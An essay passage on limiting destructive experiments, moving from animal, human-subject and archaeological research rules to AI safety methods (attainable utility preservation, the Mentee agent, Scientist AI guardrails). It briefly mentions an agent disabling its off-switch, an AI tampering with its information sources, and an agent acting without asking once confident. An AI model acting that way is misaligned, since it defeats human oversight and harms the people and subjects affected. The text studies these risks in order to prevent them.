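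The duty to reduce the number of animals used is weaker against a completeness objective, because the minimum number depends on the objective. Mapping a mouse's brain, for example, requires at least one mouse. But under the European Union's rules, evaluators also examine the objectives and weigh the expected benefits against the animals' "suffering, pain and distress". No project may start without a favourable evaluation. *Evaluación y evaluación retrospectiva* (2013) explains that the evaluators must be independent of the people doing the study.

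This shared definition of harm makes the system workable, but it excludes some damage. The directive does not count killing an animal solely for its tissue as a procedure. A researcher who painlessly kills a mouse and then slices its brain is therefore not bound by most of these limits.

Human subjects help decide how much harm is too much. The Common Rule, a US regulation, generally requires researchers to explain the foreseeable risks and obtain consent, and participants can leave at any time without penalty. A review board, with at least one member who has no other tie to the institution, must also approve the study and can stop it. Researchers forgo whatever they would have learned from people who refuse, such as a kidney patient who turns down a biopsy. Consent can't protect a fish or a scroll, because neither can refuse.

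Archaeologists can protect sites, which can't refuse to be studied, by leaving parts of them undug. Digging destroys the arrangement of layers that helps date what is found, so UNESCO's *Recommendation on International Principles Applicable to Archaeological Excavations* (1956) asks countries to consider leaving some sites wholly or partly untouched until techniques improve. It also suggests leaving "witness" areas undug on large sites so that later archaeologists can check the earlier conclusions. Provided the site survives, these limits mostly delay what archaeologists can learn from it.

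The wording is mild, and the policy depends heavily on archaeologists believing that their successors will dig better. *The Venice Charter*, an international statement on conserving monuments, says excavators should follow the recommendation, which made it part of the profession's standards. Other people also have a say in what counts as damage. Where a site is part of the living traditions of indigenous peoples, ICOMOS's *Charter for the Protection and Management of the Archaeological Heritage* calls the participation of local cultural groups essential.

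These rules would still apply if an AI proposed the experiments and people carried them out. A patient could refuse a biopsy the AI proposed, and an evaluator could reject its plan. But both might depend on the AI for an honest account of the risks and benefits, and it could write proposals much faster than a committee could read them.

### A charge for side effects

The evaluators start with a definition of harm, but the designer of an AI may be unable to list everything it could damage. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, suggest charging an agent for changing what it could still achieve. They call this *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP. The designer picks a set of *auxiliary goals*, which the agent does not pursue but uses as a test. For each one, the agent compares how well it could do after taking an action with how well it could do after waiting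 for a step:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $a$ is the action, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $R$ is the ordinary reward. $Q_i$ is the best score the agent could expect on auxiliary goal $i$ from then on, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise, the agent could disable its off-switch without penalty, since an agent that can't be switched off can achieve more.

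Suppose an agent has learned 900 of the 1,000 facts about a kidney, so dissecting it would add 0.10 to a completeness reward. The designer has chosen four auxiliary goals, with these invented scores:

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Harmless scan | Destructive scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant the kidney | 10 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Test a drug on the kidney | 10 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Label the slides | 10 | 10 | 10 |
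| Restock the shelves | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The harmless scan changes the scores by 0.4 out of 40, because it slightly delays any other use of the kidney. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty is 0.005. A destructive scan, which slices the kidney and images each slice, changes the scores by 20 out of 40, so its penalty is 0.25. This exceeds the 0.10 reward it would bring, so the agent leaves the kidney alone. If $\lambda$ were below 0.2, the agent would slice it.

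In five small grid worlds, AUP agents avoided side effects even when the auxiliary goals were random. In one test, an ordinary learning agent took the shortest route to its goal and pushed a crate into a corner, where it was permanently stuck. The AUP agent pushed the crate sideways instead, a move it could later undo. As few as five random goals were enough in that world, probably because irreversible damage tends to interfere with many goals at once.

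Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP with a single, automatically generated auxiliary goal in SafeLife, a much larger game of growing and dying cells. They measured how much each agent disturbed green cells that were unrelated to its task. On one task, AUP caused 39% as much disturbance as the same learning method without the penalty, and earned 11% more reward. On another, it reduced disturbance by only a quarter. When they set $\lambda$ too high, the agent stopped moving.

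AUP fails when people value the subject but the auxiliary goals don't depend on it. If the only goals in the table were labelling slides and restocking shelves, AUP would not penalize slicing the kidney. Adding irrelevant goals also weakens the penalty. If only two of 100 equally weighted goals needed the kidney, slicing it would change the total by 2%, and $\lambda$ would have to exceed 5 to prevent it. But in the grid worlds, any $\lambda$ above 1 kept the agent from finishing its task, because finishing ended the game and the agent could then no longer pursue the auxiliary goals.

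*Be Considerate* (2021) points out that the measure also concerns only what the agent itself could do. A laboratory robot might burn a scroll that scholars treasure without losing anything it could use. The designer could add "keep the scroll whole" as an auxiliary goal, but would then have to know in advance what needs protecting, which AUP was meant to make unnecessary.

The penalty has two further gaps. Because the agent compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, the penalty does little to prevent a second cut to a kidney that the first has ruined. The penalty also shapes what an agent eventually learns to do, so the agent can still make serious mistakes during training. Turner and colleagues warn developers not to rely blindly on even a well-tested penalty.

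Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several AI overseers and adjust $\lambda$ automatically. They tested this on a text adventure in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions and five smaller models scored them for problems such as harm and dishonesty. Without the penalty, 21.5% of Claude's choices involved avoidable ethical violations. With the penalty set to target a rate of 10%, the rate was 10.9%, and the average reward fell from 54 to 49.

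The adjustment works by trial and error. With the settings for that run, each violation raises $\lambda$ by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01. This suits frequent, minor harms, but the first violation may destroy a one-of-a-kind subject. The method can also be slow if the overseers hardly notice the harm. If slicing a kidney earns 0.10 more than waiting and changes their combined score by only 0.001, $\lambda$ has to reach 100 to prevent the slicing. If $\lambda$ starts at zero, more than 1,100 kidneys would be ruined before it got that high. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes.

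Language models may already have some idea of what counts as damage. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests how much fuel a model will use to avoid killing animals when its instructions never mention them. The benchmark measures fuel use because a model's statements about animals may not predict what it will give up for them.

Penalizing harm can also discourage useful work. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents could do favours for one another, some of which harmed a team that wasn't present. An explicit penalty cut the rate of harm among those risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of favours the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. A similar penalty on a research AI might prevent some harmless experiments along with the destructive ones.

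If people carry out the experiments, AUP works only when the agent's calculations include what those people will do. An agent that treats a proposal only as text can recommend slicing the kidney without penalty, because writing a sentence removes none of its options. An evaluator could avoid this by calculating the penalty for the experiment itself.

### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that an agent that has to try everything will eventually try something disastrous. Their paper also describes an alternative called Mentee, which never explores by itself. When it has enough to learn, it hands control to a mentor, who might be a person, and watches what happens.

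Mentee decides when to hand control to its mentor much as Inq, the same researchers' earlier agent, decides when to explore. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to gain more information from watching the mentor, and this probability falls towards zero as it learns. Otherwise, it takes the action it expects to earn the most reward.

In exchange for safer exploration, Mentee gives up the guarantee that it will eventually do as well as possible. It is guaranteed only to do at least as well as its mentor in the long run:

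$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\left(V^{\text{Mentee}} - V^{\text{mentor}}\right) \ge 0$$

Here $V$ is the expected value of future rewards. The agent may never discover a better option that the mentor wouldn't try, but it can still surpass the mentor by making better use of what it has seen. In a simulated maze, each square had a 20% chance of holding a permanent trap, and the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise wandered at random. Mentee earned more reward than the mentor and more than three agents that explored for themselves, while asking for help on only 6.7% of its steps.

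The mentor doesn't have to define damage in words, but does have to avoid causing it. A surgeon who never dissects a healthy kidney would be a good mentor for an agent in a hospital, while a brain mapper whose work involves slicing brains would teach the same agent that slicing is normal.

Mentee's safeguard covers only exploration, and Cohen and colleagues say that it doesn't make the agent safe overall. This is a serious weakness if the agent has a completeness objective. Once the agent is confident that slicing a kidney will reveal 100 more facts, it can slice without asking anyone, because slicing is now the action with the highest expected reward and no longer counts as exploration.

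The mentor's role also changes if the agent proposes experiments and people carry them out, because the mentor then approves actions instead of choosing them. Cohen and colleagues think this would be better if the mentor could always recognise a dangerous action, because the agent would lose less freedom. In a complicated setting, however, people may avoid a dangerous series of steps only because it would never occur to them, and they could miss the danger when an AI suggests it. For example, a surgeon who would never have invented a harmful procedure might still approve one.

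### A scientist that wants nothing

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals in the world, including the goal of learning more. It could tell a doctor how likely a kidney is to fail, but would have no reason of its own to look inside the kidney.

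In 2026, LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded, published *The Scientist AI*, a short, non-technical overview of the idea. In it, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide the system into a generator, which suggests explanations and arguments, and an estimator, which judges how probable they are. The generator can be biased as long as the estimator is neutral, so they train the estimator without any feedback about what its answers cause. They also label each claim in the training data with its source, so that the system learns "a surgeon wrote that the kidney was healthy" instead of assuming that it was.

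The overview acknowledges that informative experiments can do harm, and says the Scientist AI doesn't perform experiments or seek knowledge beyond what it can deduce from past data. If two theories fit the data equally well, it "rests in that ambiguity" and averages their predictions. Suppose two equally probable theories give a kidney a 20% and a 60% chance of failing this year. The AI answers 40% and has no drive to find out which theory is right. A patient might die because nobody ran the test that would have shown which was right, though a doctor could still decide to run it.

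The 2025 proposal gives the AI a larger role in that decision. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* sets out a way to choose experiments by their expected information gain:

1. The system generates a possible experiment.
2. It picks a theory that might be true, giving more probable theories a better chance.
3. It generates a result that this theory predicts.
4. It calculates how much that result would tell it about which theory is right, and uses many such calculations to train a network that estimates the information gain of new experiments.
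5. It proposes experiments at random, favouring those with larger gains, and people carry them out or simulate them.

Like a completeness objective, this score takes no account of damage. Suppose a blood test and a harmless scan would each provide 1 bit of information, while dissecting the kidney would provide 8. If the system proposed experiments in proportion to these gains, 80% of its proposals would be to dissect the kidney. The score does improve on a reward for every fact, because it counts only information that helps to decide between theories. An oddity in one kidney adds nothing to the score unless some theory under consideration depends on it.

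A guardrail is supposed to stop harmful proposals. The Scientist AI also estimates how likely each proposed experiment is to cause harm, and the system blocks those whose risk is too high. The limit is stricter when the estimate is uncertain. People still have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept. For example, a guardrail that checks only for injury to patients could let a laboratory use up an irreplaceable tissue sample. People also lose whatever they would have learned from the blocked experiments.

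Bengio and colleagues designed their proposal for an arrangement in which the AI suggests experiments and people carry them out. They recognise that an AI might tamper with its sources of information, and propose excluding such tampering from the experiments it can consider. The AI has no drive of its own to gain information, but a laboratory that asked it each day for the most informative experiment, and ran whatever passed the guardrail, would behave much like an agent rewarded for information gain. Its staff could instead choose experiments by their value of information, subtracting the damage each would do.
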